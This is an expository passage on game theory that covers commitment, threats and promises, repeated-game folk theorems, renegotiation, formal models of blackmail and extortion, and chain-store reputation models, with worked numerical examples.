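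Conitzer accepts that a game with an opening move represents all of this correctly. But a leader who can commit to any probabilities has infinitely many opening moves, so nobody can write the game out in full. Even with probabilities rounded to whole percentages, a leader with ten actions would have about 4.3 trillion mixtures to choose from. It is much faster to work with the original table and solve one small linear program for each of the follower's moves. Each program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that move a best reply, and the leader then takes the best result.

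The tantrum game has the same problem even without randomness. The leader could face a refusal at 29,524 points, so it has 2²⁹⁵²⁴ possible rules, a number with 8,888 digits. The obedience condition lets us find the three payments without listing any of these rules.

Conitzer also argues that it is easier to compare two solutions of one game than the solutions of two different games. For example, it is easy to see why the best commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. The leader can always commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best reply to it. (This assumes, as usual, that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers.)

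His closest comparison is with *correlated equilibrium*, in which each player receives a private signal recommending a move and wants to follow it. Game theorists could treat this as a Nash equilibrium of a game with added signals, but they usually study it in its own right. A linear program can find the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader. A committed leader doesn't have to want to follow its own signal, so if we delete the conditions that ensure it does, the same program finds the leader's best commitment. With fewer conditions, the leader does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium.

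Conitzer thinks the larger game may be the easiest way to justify the commitment solution in terms of what the players know and believe. He also cites Schelling's concern that once a model includes commitment as a move, we are no longer studying commitment itself. The tantrum game with an opening move has this limitation, because it assumes a machine that carries out the rule and leaves out how a real leader could get one.

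### Schelling's four terms

Schelling named several ways a leader can use its opening move. An *unconditional commitment* fixes what a player will do whatever the other player does, which has the same effect as moving first. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

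Schelling describes a *threat* as a commitment to a strategy for the second move, which fixes how a player will respond. He uses the word only when the threatener would prefer not to carry it out. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot him is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is a *warning*, because you would want to call them anyway. A warning needs evidence about what the speaker would want to do, but no commitment. A successful warning benefits both sides by preventing something neither wants.

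Schelling's vocabulary differs from the one game theorists use today. He would call their credible threat a warning, and a threat in his sense always needs commitment.

He found a *promise* harder to define. It could be defined as a commitment that the other side welcomes, but he gives a game in which a promise leaves the other side worse off. In the version below, the follower moves first, the leader replies, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

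| | Follower refuses | Follower complies |
|---|---|---|
| Leader replies mildly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Leader replies harshly | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

A leader without commitment would be mild after a refusal and harsh after compliance, so the follower refuses and gets 5. If the leader commits only to being harsh after a refusal, the follower still refuses, because it would get 1 by refusing and 0 by complying. The leader also has to promise to be mild if the follower complies. The follower then complies, and each gets 4. If the leader couldn't make that promise, it would have no reason to make the threat, and the follower would get 5.

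Schelling then suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other side can enforce or release as it chooses. This is closer to his 1956 essay, where he said that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner, and the prisoner may want to promise not to inform on him, but neither can make the promise binding. This definition also fails when a player makes its promise good by an irreversible act, because nobody can release it from that act. Schelling concludes that it is probably best to treat threats and promises as two aspects of the same tactic, in which a player binds itself to respond in chosen ways to what the other does.

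The tantrum leader's rule is both a threat to punish the follower for missing any of the three payments and a promise to leave it alone afterwards.

### The cost of keeping one's word

Schelling observed that a threat, unlike a promise, hurts its maker when it fails rather than when it succeeds. In the tantrum game, the leader never has to punish a follower who pays as agreed, so it needs its commitment only at positions that play never reaches.

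The opposite is true in the 11-round prisoner's dilemma with a leader. If the follower leaves the agreed sequence, the leader defects in every later round, which it would want to do anyway, so the threat is credible without commitment. But the leader must also cooperate in the last three rounds, against its own interest. If it defected in rounds 10 and 11, it would get 5 instead of 3 in round 10 and 1 instead of 0 in round 11. The follower already plans to defect in round 11, so it cannot punish the leader. Without commitment, the leader would therefore defect and gain those 3 points.

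A player who promises more than necessary gives up the excess every time the other side complies, but a player who threatens more than necessary loses nothing as long as the threat works. This is why the tantrum leader can threaten ten punishments to collect three payments.

Threats sometimes fail. Suppose that, with probability P, the follower never hears the announcement and refuses in every round, so the committed leader has to punish ten times. The leader then gets 3 with probability 1 − P and −10 with probability P, so the leader's expected payoff is positive only if P is below 3/13, about 23 per cent.

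Schelling concluded that the risk of failure is a reason to prefer moderate threats. Suppose the leader wants only one payment and P is 15 per cent. If it threatens ten punishments, it loses 0.65 on average. If it threatens only three, just enough to make the follower willing to pay, it gains 0.4 on average. Schelling added that someone whose only available punishment is very large can scale it down by threatening to use it with some probability.

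### When the leader would punish anyway

Whether a leader wants to punish is separate from whether it can commit, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows the leader's total in the ten-round game for each, if the leader doesn't randomise.

| | Leader can commit | Leader cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| Each punishment costs the leader 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each punishment gains the leader 0.2 | 3 | 2 |

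A leader who gains from punishing but can't commit has a fully credible threat. The leader still collects no payments, because the follower would face later punishments even after paying. The leader's total of 2 comes entirely from punishing ten times.

If this leader can commit, it promises to leave the follower alone after three payments, giving up the 1.4 it could gain by punishing. If the follower obeys when indifferent, the leader can do slightly better by announcing that it will also punish once after the third payment. The follower then loses 10 whether it obeys or refuses from the start, and the leader gets 3.2.

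Some commitments work by changing the leader's payoffs. Schelling describes commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to breaking its word, and notes that the penalty need not be unlimited. Suppose the tantrum leader, who loses 1 from each punishment, arranges beforehand to forfeit 1.5 whenever it skips a punishment that its rule requires. After a refusal, it would then rather punish than forfeit 1.5. Its rule requires no punishment after three payments, so the leader still does not punish in that case. With these payoffs, ordinary backward induction leads to three payments. A penalty of 0.5 would be too small, because the leader would rather forfeit it than punish, and the follower would foresee this and refuse.

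### When commitment adds nothing

Commitment is worth nothing to a leader whose threat is credible and whose punishments are harsh enough. If a punishment lowers the follower's payoff by 4 and raises the leader's by 0.2, the follower pays in all ten rounds without any commitment. The leader gets 10, and no binding rule could get it more. If the same punishment instead lowers the leader's payoff by 1, the leader gets 0 without commitment, so commitment is worth the full 10.

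Commitment is also useless when even a binding threat is too weak. For example, with two rounds, a price of 3 and a punishment of 1, the leader gets 0 with or without commitment.

In a *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the best commitment neither helps nor hurts. Conitzer points out that this is John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Each player has a strategy that guarantees it a certain average payoff, and the other player can hold it to that amount. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses, but one who commits to choosing each move with probability one third does as well as without commitment.

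We can make the tantrum game zero-sum by letting the leader gain whatever the follower loses, 3 from a payment and 1 from a punishment. Without commitment, the follower refuses in every round and the leader punishes every refusal, gaining 10 in total. Commitment can't raise the leader's total, because the follower can always limit its losses to 10 by refusing every time. Commitment helps in the original game because punishment hurts both players, so the leader would not carry it out without commitment.

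Conitzer also discusses security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets and an attacker chooses a target. Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011 that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if any guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can therefore use the same schedule whether or not the attacker can study it beforehand.

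### Two commitments in one negotiation

Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a negotiation in which either side could gain from commitment. A proposer privately sees a set of possible policies and proposes one. A responder then accepts it or keeps the status quo, which gives both players 0. The responder can only sometimes judge the proposal, and otherwise knows only that the proposer chose it from a larger set.

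The example has eight policies, and the responder can judge a proposal with probability 1/4. Each policy has a random value x that averages 1. The proposer gets x from the policy and the responder gets 2 − x, so a policy with x above 2 harms the responder. A random policy would benefit both sides on average, but the proposer is tempted to pick the one with the highest x.

A responder that can't judge the proposal should neither always accept nor always refuse. If it always accepted, the proposer would offer harmful policies so often that refusing would be better. If it always refused, the proposer would have no reason to offer harmful policies, so accepting would be better. In equilibrium, such a responder accepts about 17 per cent of the time. The proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides about 84 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of all proposals pass. The proposer's average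 payoff is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10.

If the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both, the responder could safely accept, and the proposer's average would rise to 1.47 and the responder's to 0.53. This is a promise in Schelling's sense, and keeping it sometimes means giving up a better payoff. About 69 per cent of the time, at least one of the eight policies has an x above 2, and the proposer must then pass over its favourite. Even giving up control would help the proposer. If someone picked one of the eight policies at random, the responder would accept whenever it couldn't judge the policy, and the proposer would average 0.90.

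Ali and colleagues prove that the responder's equilibrium payoff falls towards zero as the number of policies grows, because the proposer can then nearly always find a policy that leaves the responder only slightly better off than the status quo. With commitment, the responder can keep much more. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 3 and there are very many policies, Ali and colleagues' formula gives a committed responder an average payoff of 0.5. It accepts only policies with x close to 0, which are worth almost 2 to it, and only when it can judge them.

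This commitment is a threat to refuse policies that would benefit both sides, so carrying it out hurts both, as a tantrum does. But the responder can't judge three out of four proposals, and it has to refuse those even when the proposer has done what the responder wanted. The responder therefore suffers losses from its threat even though the threat works, unlike the tantrum leader, who sees every payment.

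The proposer benefits from being able to commit to a promise only while the responder often can't judge what is proposed. With eight policies, once the responder can judge about two thirds of proposals, the risk of being caught restrains the proposer enough that the responder accepts every proposal it can't judge. Ali and colleagues show that from that point on, the proposer gains nothing from being able to commit.

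## Threats that are credible without commitment

Without commitment, the leader in the ten-round game has no reason to punish a refusal, because the rest of the game goes the same way whether it punishes or not. The leader would want to carry out its threat if letting a refusal pass would leave it worse off later. Some changes to the game have this effect, such as adding another game after the last round or leaving the players unsure which round is the last. It also matters whether the leader can inflict the harm only once or repeatedly.

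### A second game at the end

Suppose the players play a single tantrum round, with a price of 3 and a punishment of 1, and then a *coordination game*, in which each does best by matching the other. Each player chooses High or Low without seeing the other's choice. Both get 4 if both choose High, 0 if both choose Low, and −1 if they choose differently. Since each wants to match the other, the coordination game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both choose High and one where both choose Low.

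The players can now base their choice in the second game on what happened in the first, choosing High if the follower paid and Low if it refused.

| Tantrum round | Coordination game | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower pays | Both choose High | 5 | 1 |
| The follower refuses and the leader lets it pass | Both choose Low | 0 | 0 |
| The follower refuses and the leader punishes | Both choose Low | −1 | −1 |

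The follower pays because it ends with 1 instead of 0. The leader doesn't have to act irrationally to carry out the threat. Moving to Low after a refusal lowers each player's payoff by 4, but neither can avoid the loss alone. A leader who chose High while the follower chose Low would get −1 instead of 0.

The coordination game can also make tantrums credible, even in a long game. Suppose ten tantrum rounds come before it, and the leader demands payments in rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10. If the follower refuses in round 1, 4 or 7, the leader punishes it in that round and the next two, then returns to the schedule. If the follower refuses in round 10, the leader does not punish it, and both choose Low in the coordination game. If the leader ever skips a punishment, the follower never pays again and both choose Low in the coordination game.

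The leader has the least future payoff at stake after a refusal in round 7. Three punishments reduce its payoff by 3 but preserve the payment in round 10 and the 4 from High, so it gains 2 overall by punishing and 0 by giving up. In rounds 1, 4 and 7 the follower is indifferent, as under the short punishments described earlier, and by the usual convention it pays. In round 10 the follower gives up 3 to get 4.

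The leader collects four payments, and no commitment could have guaranteed it a fifth. Five payments would leave the follower with −11 after the coordination game, whereas always refusing would leave it with at least about −10.2. With 100 tantrum rounds, the same schedule brings in 34 payments, although the coordination game is still worth only 4 to each player.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, treat every repeated game as a finite stretch of rounds followed by an "end-game". They find that the end-game must have several equilibria, with payoffs far enough apart that the players fear the bad ones. The end-game only has to stop cooperation from unravelling in the last few rounds. Threats in earlier rounds come from within the repeated game, as the three-round punishments do here. They show that uncertainty about a player's payoffs, as in reputation models,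 can create such an end-game, and so can a willingness to overlook small losses.

### Which finite games allow this

If one round of the repeated game has several equilibria, the last rounds can serve as the end-game. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that such a game, if long enough, has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come as close as we like to almost any feasible and individually rational outcome. An outcome is *feasible* if some mixture of moves in the one-round game produces it on average, and *individually rational* if each player gets at least its threat value.

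Their theorem requires that each player have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game and that the players' interests not be tied together too closely. Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper shows that the second condition is unnecessary when there are only two players. In the proof, the players spend the final rounds on equilibria that everyone likes, but if a player has deviated, they play that player's worst equilibrium instead. The number of final rounds does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game these rounds hardly affect the average payoff.

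The tantrum game fails the condition on equilibrium payoffs. When the follower loses 3 by paying and 1 by being punished, one round has only one equilibrium, and both players get 0 in it. Raising the loss from punishment to 4 would add only a Nash equilibrium that rests on an empty threat. Trockel's version of the chain store game meets the condition because the store chooses its response before it knows whether a competitor has entered. Each town then has two equilibria, and each side's payoff differs between them.

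Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found the exact condition, *recursively distinct Nash payoffs*. It is enough for one player to start with two different equilibrium payoffs, if the others can use the threat of the worse one to create further threats.

His example has three players. Players 1 and 2 each get 2 in every equilibrium of the one-round game, but player 3 can get 2 or 3. The threat of ending the game with an equilibrium that gives player 3 only 2 can therefore induce player 3 to make a move it dislikes for several rounds beforehand. While player 3 makes that move, player 2's equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2, so player 2 also has something to lose. Threats to players 2 and 3 can then induce them to make moves that leave player 1 with 0. Without discounting, player 3 has more than one subgame perfect payoff in a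 game of any length, but player 2 does only if the game has at least five rounds, and player 1 only if it has at least 19.

If the chain cannot reach every player, the players it leaves out get their one-round equilibrium payoff in every subgame perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. In the tantrum game the chain can't start, because each player gets the same payoff in every one-round equilibrium.

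Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, found a mistake in Smith's proof. The mistake concerns games in which two players have identical interests and a player could gain by provoking its own punishment. Demeze-Jouatsa gave a new proof, so the theorem still holds.

A leader who only wants a payment does not need the full theorem. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, give a two-round game in which one player gets 1 whatever happens, while the other gets 3 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. In the first round, the second player accepts 2 although it could take 3, because taking 3 would reduce its second-round payoff from 3 to 1. Like the tantrum leader, the threatener loses nothing by carrying out its threat. Yang and Rinard also construct games in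 which such threats work only after a very large number of repetitions.

### Calling off the punishment

If the follower refuses in the single tantrum round, the plan requires both players to choose Low in the coordination game that follows and get 0, but both would rather choose High and get 4. If they can talk before they choose, they have reason to ignore the refusal and agree on High. A follower who expects this refuses and ends with 4 instead of 1.

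Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, uses a similar example. Two players can get 4 each in the first of two rounds, but either could get 5 by cheating. They deter cheating by planning to play an equilibrium worth 3 each in the second round if nobody cheats and one worth 1 each if somebody does. Ray argues that if the players can pick the best equilibrium by talking at the start, they can presumably talk again before the second round and pick the equilibrium worth 3. The threat then no longer deters cheating, so cooperation in the first round breaks down.

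An equilibrium is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never agree to abandon its punishments. A punishment can pass this test if the punisher prefers it to forgiveness. Suppose the second game had one equilibrium that gave the leader 2 and the follower 4, and another that gave the leader 2.5 and the follower 0, and that the players moved to the second equilibrium after a refusal. The follower would still pay, since it would get 1 in total by paying and 0 by refusing. If the follower refused, the leader would reject any proposal to return to the first equilibrium, because it would lose 0.5. The leader would still prefer to be paid, which would bring its total to 3.

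Benoit and Krishna (1993) showed in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that, as the number of rounds grows, the set of renegotiation-proof payoffs converges either to a single point or to a connected part of the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. The possibility of renegotiation therefore rules out many threats, but in some games enough threats remain credible to support efficient play.

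A threat that is credible without commitment can be available in some rounds of a game and not in others. Ray describes a lender who can direct a borrower's loan to a good project or a bad one and earns the same interest on both. The lender loses nothing by imposing the bad project after a default, so it has no reason to agree to forgive the default. The borrower has more to lose when more rounds remain, so the lender can safely lend more in earlier rounds. The safe loan might be 100 in the last round, 120 in the round before and 144 in the round before that.

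But the bad project can take only loans below a certain size. If that limit is 150, a loan of about 173 one round earlier is too large for it, so the lender would lose interest income by imposing the bad project. Both sides would then want to forgive a default, and in the round before that only a loan of 100 is safe. In a long game the loans shrink from round to round, jump back up and shrink again.

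Players may also be able to deter renegotiation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models each proposal to abandon a bad equilibrium as a move in the game. Later play can punish the player who made the proposal and reward the one who rejected it, much as a briber might be punished and the person who exposed the bribe rewarded. This requires later rounds, so it could not protect a threat carried out in the last round from renegotiation.

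### No known last round

Backward induction requires a known last round. Suppose the tantrum game has no fixed last round, and both players have a discount factor of 0.95. If the discount factor reflects only a 5% chance that the game ends after each round, the players expect about 20 rounds but never know whether the current round is the last.

The leader demands a payment in rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on. If the follower refuses, the leader punishes the follower in that round and the next three, then returns to the schedule. If the leader ever fails to carry out a required punishment, the follower never pays again and the leader never punishes again.

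A follower who faces a demand loses 3 by paying. If it refuses, it loses

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ = 3.71,

and the later demands are the same in both cases, so it pays. Demands every third round would be too frequent, because three rounds of punishment are worth only 2.85 to the follower.

Now suppose the follower has refused. The four punishments would cost the leader 3.71 as well. But if it carries them out, it can expect a payment of 1 after four rounds, another after eight, and so on, and these are worth

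0.95⁴ + 0.95⁸ + 0.95¹² + … = 0.95⁴/(1 − 0.95⁴) = 4.39.

The leader gains 0.68 overall if it punishes and 0 if it gives up. Its incentive to continue grows throughout the punishment, because fewer punishments remain and the next payment is closer.

The follower's refusal to pay a leader who has backed down is also credible. The follower expects no more punishments, so it has no reason to pay, and the leader has no reason to punish because it expects no more payments.

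The leader's own cost, which didn't matter to a committed leader, now limits what it can threaten. Four punishments are worthwhile only if each costs the leader less than about 1.18 (4.39 divided by 3.71). The leader must also be patient, because it bears the cost of punishing before it receives the payments. This schedule requires a discount factor of at least about 0.81 for the follower and at least about 0.94 for the leader.

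An infinitely repeated game can still unravel if players come to discount the future too heavily. Benoît and Krishna give a prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts close to 1 and falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round and mutual defection gives 0. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, the immediate gain is 3. Late in the game, all future cooperation is worth only a little more than 2, so players defect, and cooperation unravels back to the first round. If defecting pays 4, the immediate gain is only 2, and players who start out patient enough can cooperate.

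The infinite version is also vulnerable to renegotiation. After a refusal, carrying out the four punishments leaves the leader with 0.68 and the follower with −16.9. If they ignored the refusal and waited for the next scheduled demand, the leader would have 4.39 and the follower −13.2. Both would rather skip the punishment, and a follower who expects this refuses.

The usual test for infinite games is *weak renegotiation-proofness*. An equilibrium passes if none of its possible continuations is better for both players than another. An equilibrium with threats could come closer to passing if the leader responded to a refusal by demanding extra payments instead of punishing the follower, because the leader gains from the payments. But a follower who refuses those too must eventually face a tantrum, which both players would again rather skip. The outcome with no payments passes because it repeats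 a one-round equilibrium after every history, which *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes is always enough to pass.

### What the folk theorem allows

The outcome with no payments also remains a subgame perfect equilibrium of the infinite game. If the follower always refuses and the leader never punishes, neither can gain by changing its plan at any point.

There are many more equilibria. Economists call the general result the *folk theorem* because they knew a version of it before anyone published one. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves it for subgame perfect equilibria with discounting. In any infinitely repeated game with two players, every feasible outcome that gives each player more than that player's threat value is an equilibrium outcome if the players are patient enough. With more than two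 players, the theorem needs a further condition that makes it possible to reward players for carrying out punishments.

In their proof for two players, if either player departs from the agreed play, each holds the other to its threat value for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed play. A player who departs from the punishment restarts the count, so even the punisher has a reason to carry it out. In the tantrum game, the follower would refuse and the leader would punish during these rounds. A leader who skipped a tantrum would only delay the return of the payments.

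Fudenberg and Maskin's players move at the same time, but their reasoning also applies to the tantrum game. The leader's threat value is 0 per round and the follower's is −1. Very patient players can therefore sustain any average payoff for the leader from 0 up to almost one third of a payment per round, the most a leader who can commit can get.

The theorem does not select one of these outcomes, and some of them include regular punishments. If the follower paid in 25 per cent of the rounds and the leader punished in 15 per cent, the leader would average 0.1 and the follower −0.9, and sufficiently patient players could sustain that too. Both would do better with fewer punishments, but neither can bring this about alone. Under the theorem, a threat can work without commitment, but only if the follower expects the equilibrium in which it does. A leader who can commit avoids this problem because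 its announcement settles what the follower should expect.

An older result, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman, uses a milder punishment, in which the players return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game after any deviation. This can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better by cooperating than in that equilibrium. It can't make the follower pay in the tantrum game, because the follower gets 0 in the one-round equilibrium and less than 0 if it pays. The leader has to threaten something worse than that equilibrium, so it needs a reason to carry out the threat.

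The same limit applies to a recent proposal for games with a known last round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) lets players place money with a neutral intermediary in each round, and a player who deviates forfeits it. The deposits substitute for future rounds, since a player in the last round still has its accumulated deposits to lose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two or three rounds can be enough for cooperation. The players pay in voluntarily because each expects to do better than in its worst equilibrium of the one-round game. The follower in the tantrum game would have no such reason to pay in.

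### A harm that can happen only once

The leader in the infinite tantrum game wants to punish because the game goes on afterwards. But many threats can be carried out only once. A blackmailer can't publish the same secret twice, and a manager who has dismissed a worker has nothing left to threaten that worker with. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier 2002) studies such a threat. The threatener can't commit to carrying it out if the victim refuses to pay, or to leaving the victim alone after being paid.

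Suppose the threatener holds a letter that would embarrass the victim. In each round the victim pays some amount, possibly nothing, and the threatener then decides whether to publish. Publishing ends the game.

Suppose first that the threatener would lose 1 by publishing. At any point in the game, whatever the victim has already paid, the threatener's payoff from then on is −1 if it publishes immediately and at least 0 if it keeps the letter private forever, because the victim's payments can't be negative. It therefore never publishes, so the victim has no reason to pay. This argument doesn't rely on a last round, so it holds even if the game never ends.

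Now suppose the threatener would gain 2 by publishing and the victim would lose 10, with a discount factor of 0.95. In a game with a known last round, the threatener publishes in that round even if the victim has just paid, so the victim does not pay then. In the round before, waiting would only reduce the value of the gain from 2 to 1.9, so the threatener publishes at once. The same reasoning applies in every earlier round, so in the first round the victim pays nothing and the threatener publishes. Both would have been better off with a single payment of, say, 5 in return for silence, but a threatener who had taken the 5 would still gain 2 by publishing.

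Without a last round, the victim can buy silence with a stream of payments. The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* work out the range for a model of this kind. The payment per round can lie anywhere between (1 − δ) times the threatener's gain and (1 − δ) times the victim's loss, which is between 0.1 and 0.5 here. (The lower end rises slightly, to about 0.105, if the threatener can take a payment and publish in the same round.)

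If the victim pays 0.3 per round, a threatener who has just been paid expects later payments worth 5.7, so it prefers waiting to publishing, which would give it 2. The victim loses 6 by paying for ever and 10 if the threatener publishes. If the victim pays too little, both expect no further payments, and the threatener then publishes because 2 is better than nothing. The threat is therefore credible on its own, but the promise to stay silent depends on the future payments. As in the tantrum game, the bad outcome also remains an equilibrium, in which the threatener expects no payments and publishes immediately.

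Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, apply the same idea to an aggressor who would gain from a war. If neither side is risk-averse, a country can buy peace with regular tribute, even if each payment strengthens the aggressor. If both are risk-averse, the growing demands can become so painful that the weaker country prefers to fight early.

### Small risks and small leaks

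Schwarz and Sonin's main result concerns an aggressor that would be worse off from a war. Shavell and Spier's argument implies that such an aggressor can extract nothing by threatening to start one. Schwarz and Sonin also let it take an action that everyone can see and that leads to war only with some probability.

Suppose a war would cost the aggressor 1 and the victim 4 in every later period, and the aggressor demands 3 per period. If the victim stops paying, the aggressor takes a step that carries a 10 per cent risk of war. If war doesn't follow, the payments resume. If the aggressor doesn't take the step, the victim concludes that it never will and pays nothing more.

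After a refusal, the aggressor gets 0 by doing nothing and an average of 2.6 per period by taking the step (3 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1). It would accept any risk of war below 75 per cent, but not a certain war. By refusing, the victim briefly avoids a payment but faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 4 per period for ever instead of 3. If the aggressor can repeat the step quickly enough, the victim does better to pay. Schwarz and Sonin show that the payments can come close to the victim's whole loss from a war.

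Their model also has an equilibrium with no payments and others in which the players repeatedly risk war. In one of these, the victim stops paying for a month every year, the aggressor takes the dangerous step at the end of the month, and payments resume if there is no war. Both players could avoid the danger, but each would be worse off if it alone deviated. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's attacks and Britain's slow concessions fit this kind of pattern, but they offer this as an illustration and do not test it.

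A threatener can also divide the harm itself. Schwarz and Sonin's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made him hated in both countries, and the king did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and hints. France let him stay and paid him an allowance.

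An example with invented numbers shows why the small leak was more believable. Suppose publishing all the letters would reduce the king's and d'Eon's payoffs by 100 each, and publishing a fraction of them would reduce each payoff by that fraction of 100. The discount factor is 0.95. The king pays 3 per round while the letters are secret, and proportionately less after a leak, because d'Eon has less left to reveal. If the king refuses to pay and d'Eon does not respond, the king never pays again.

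| Share of the remaining letters published after a refusal | D'Eon's immediate loss | Value of later payments | D'Eon's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 | 51.3 | 41.3 |
| Half | 50 | 28.5 | −21.5 |
| All | 100 | 0 | −100 |

D'Eon gets 0 if he does nothing, so he would publish a tenth but not half. The threat of a tenth is enough to make the king pay, because paying forever costs the king 60 in present value, while refusing once and then resuming the reduced payments costs him 61.3 (10 from the leak and 51.3 from the payments).

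Changing the price would not make the threat to publish half work. D'Eon would carry it out only if the king had been paying at least 5.26 per round, and the king would rather accept the leak than pay more than 4.76.

Inflicting a large harm costs the threatener more than inflicting a small one and leaves it less to threaten with afterwards. If the harm is total, no later payments remain to make up for the cost. After a small harm, the threatener keeps most of its power over the victim, so when the victim refuses, carrying out the threat has a small immediate cost and can protect a long stream of later payments.

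This works only if the threatener always has more harm left to threaten. D'Eon leaks a tenth of what remains each time, so he always has something left. If he instead had ten separate letters that each cost him 10 to publish, publishing the last one would gain him nothing, so the king would pay nothing to keep it secret. Publishing the ninth would then earn d'Eon nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier letter. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer with any finite number of costly harms extracts nothing, even in a game without a last round.

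## Reputation: when the follower is unsure about the leader

A blackmailer with ten letters extracts nothing, but only if the victim is certain that publishing would hurt the blackmailer. The leader's gain of zero in the tantrum game depends on the same certainty. Two papers published together in 1982 found that replacing this certainty with a small doubt can give the leader nearly everything it would get from commitment.

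### A store that might like to fight

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, returned to Selten's chain store, which faces a series of possible entrants. In their version the store is one of two *types*, weak or strong. A weak store loses by fighting, as in Selten's game, while a strong store would rather fight than give way. The store knows its own type, and the entrants initially believe it is strong with probability p.

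| What happens in a town | Entrant | Weak store | Strong store |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| It enters and the store gives way | b | 0 | −1 |
| It enters and the store fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here a is above 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling Selten's payoffs gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

The last entrant knows that only a strong store would fight it. Entering gives it b − p on average, so it stays out if p is above b.

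Suppose two entrants remain and p is below b. If a weak store always fought the first, the last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway, so the weak store would have fought for no benefit. If a weak store never fought, the last entrant would conclude from a fight that the store was strong and would stay out, so a weak store would gain by fighting. A weak store therefore has to randomise, fighting just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's estimate to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a fight is p divided by the overall chance of a fight, so that chance must be p/b. The first entrant stays out if this chance is above b, which means that p is above b².

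Each additional town multiplies the threshold by b. With k entrants left, the next one stays out if p is above bᵏ. A store that gives way even once reveals that it is weak. The estimate then drops to 0, Selten's argument applies, and every later entrant comes in.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose b = 1/2 and the entrants think there is one chance in a thousand that the store is strong. The table shows what happens if nobody has entered so far.

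| Entrants left | Threshold | Chance of a fight after entry | The next entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/2,048 | 100% | Stays out |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 51.2% | Stays out |
| 9 | 1/512 | 25.6% | Enters |

With 11 or more competitors left, even a weak store would certainly fight, because giving way would cost it too much later. The first 11 competitors in Selten's 20-town game therefore stay out, and the twelfth enters.

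From then on, the weak store bluffs less and less reliably. It gives way to the twelfth competitor about three times in four, after which all the remaining competitors enter. If it fights, the estimate rises to 1/256, exactly the threshold with eight entrants left. The next competitor is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/a, or two thirds. This makes the weak store willing to randomise, since fighting loses it 1 but gains it 1.5 two times in three. If that competitor enters, the store fights with probability about one half, and a second fight doubles the estimate to 1/128. In the last town a weak store always gives way.

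On average, bluffing in the last nine towns earns the weak store no more than giving way would. With Selten's payoffs, it expects 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73, compared with 40 under backward induction and 100 with commitment. With 1,000 towns it would expect 4,973 out of a possible 5,000, because the final stretch would still be nine towns long. That stretch lengthens only slowly as the entrants' initial doubt shrinks. If they see one chance in a million that the store is strong, deterrence lasts while 20 or more entrants remain, so in Selten's 20-town game it keeps out only the first.

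Unlike the occasional mistakes in Rosenthal's model, a fight here is evidence about the store's type, so it changes what later entrants expect.

The result depends on an assumption about how entrants interpret the store's actions. Suppose b = 1/2, two entrants remain, and the store is strong with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, both types of store give way to the first entrant because the second would treat a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such beliefs by requiring that a fight never make the store look weaker. Equilibrium play is then unique unless the starting probability that the store is strong falls exactly on a threshold. Kreps and Wilson also suspected that a theorist could get any result out of a long game by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and game theory has no rule for choosing it.

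### Stores that follow a rule

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), working independently, model the entrants' doubt differently in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Any store that weighs its options loses by fighting, but the entrants see a small probability that the store simply follows a rule, either to fight everyone or to give way to everyone.

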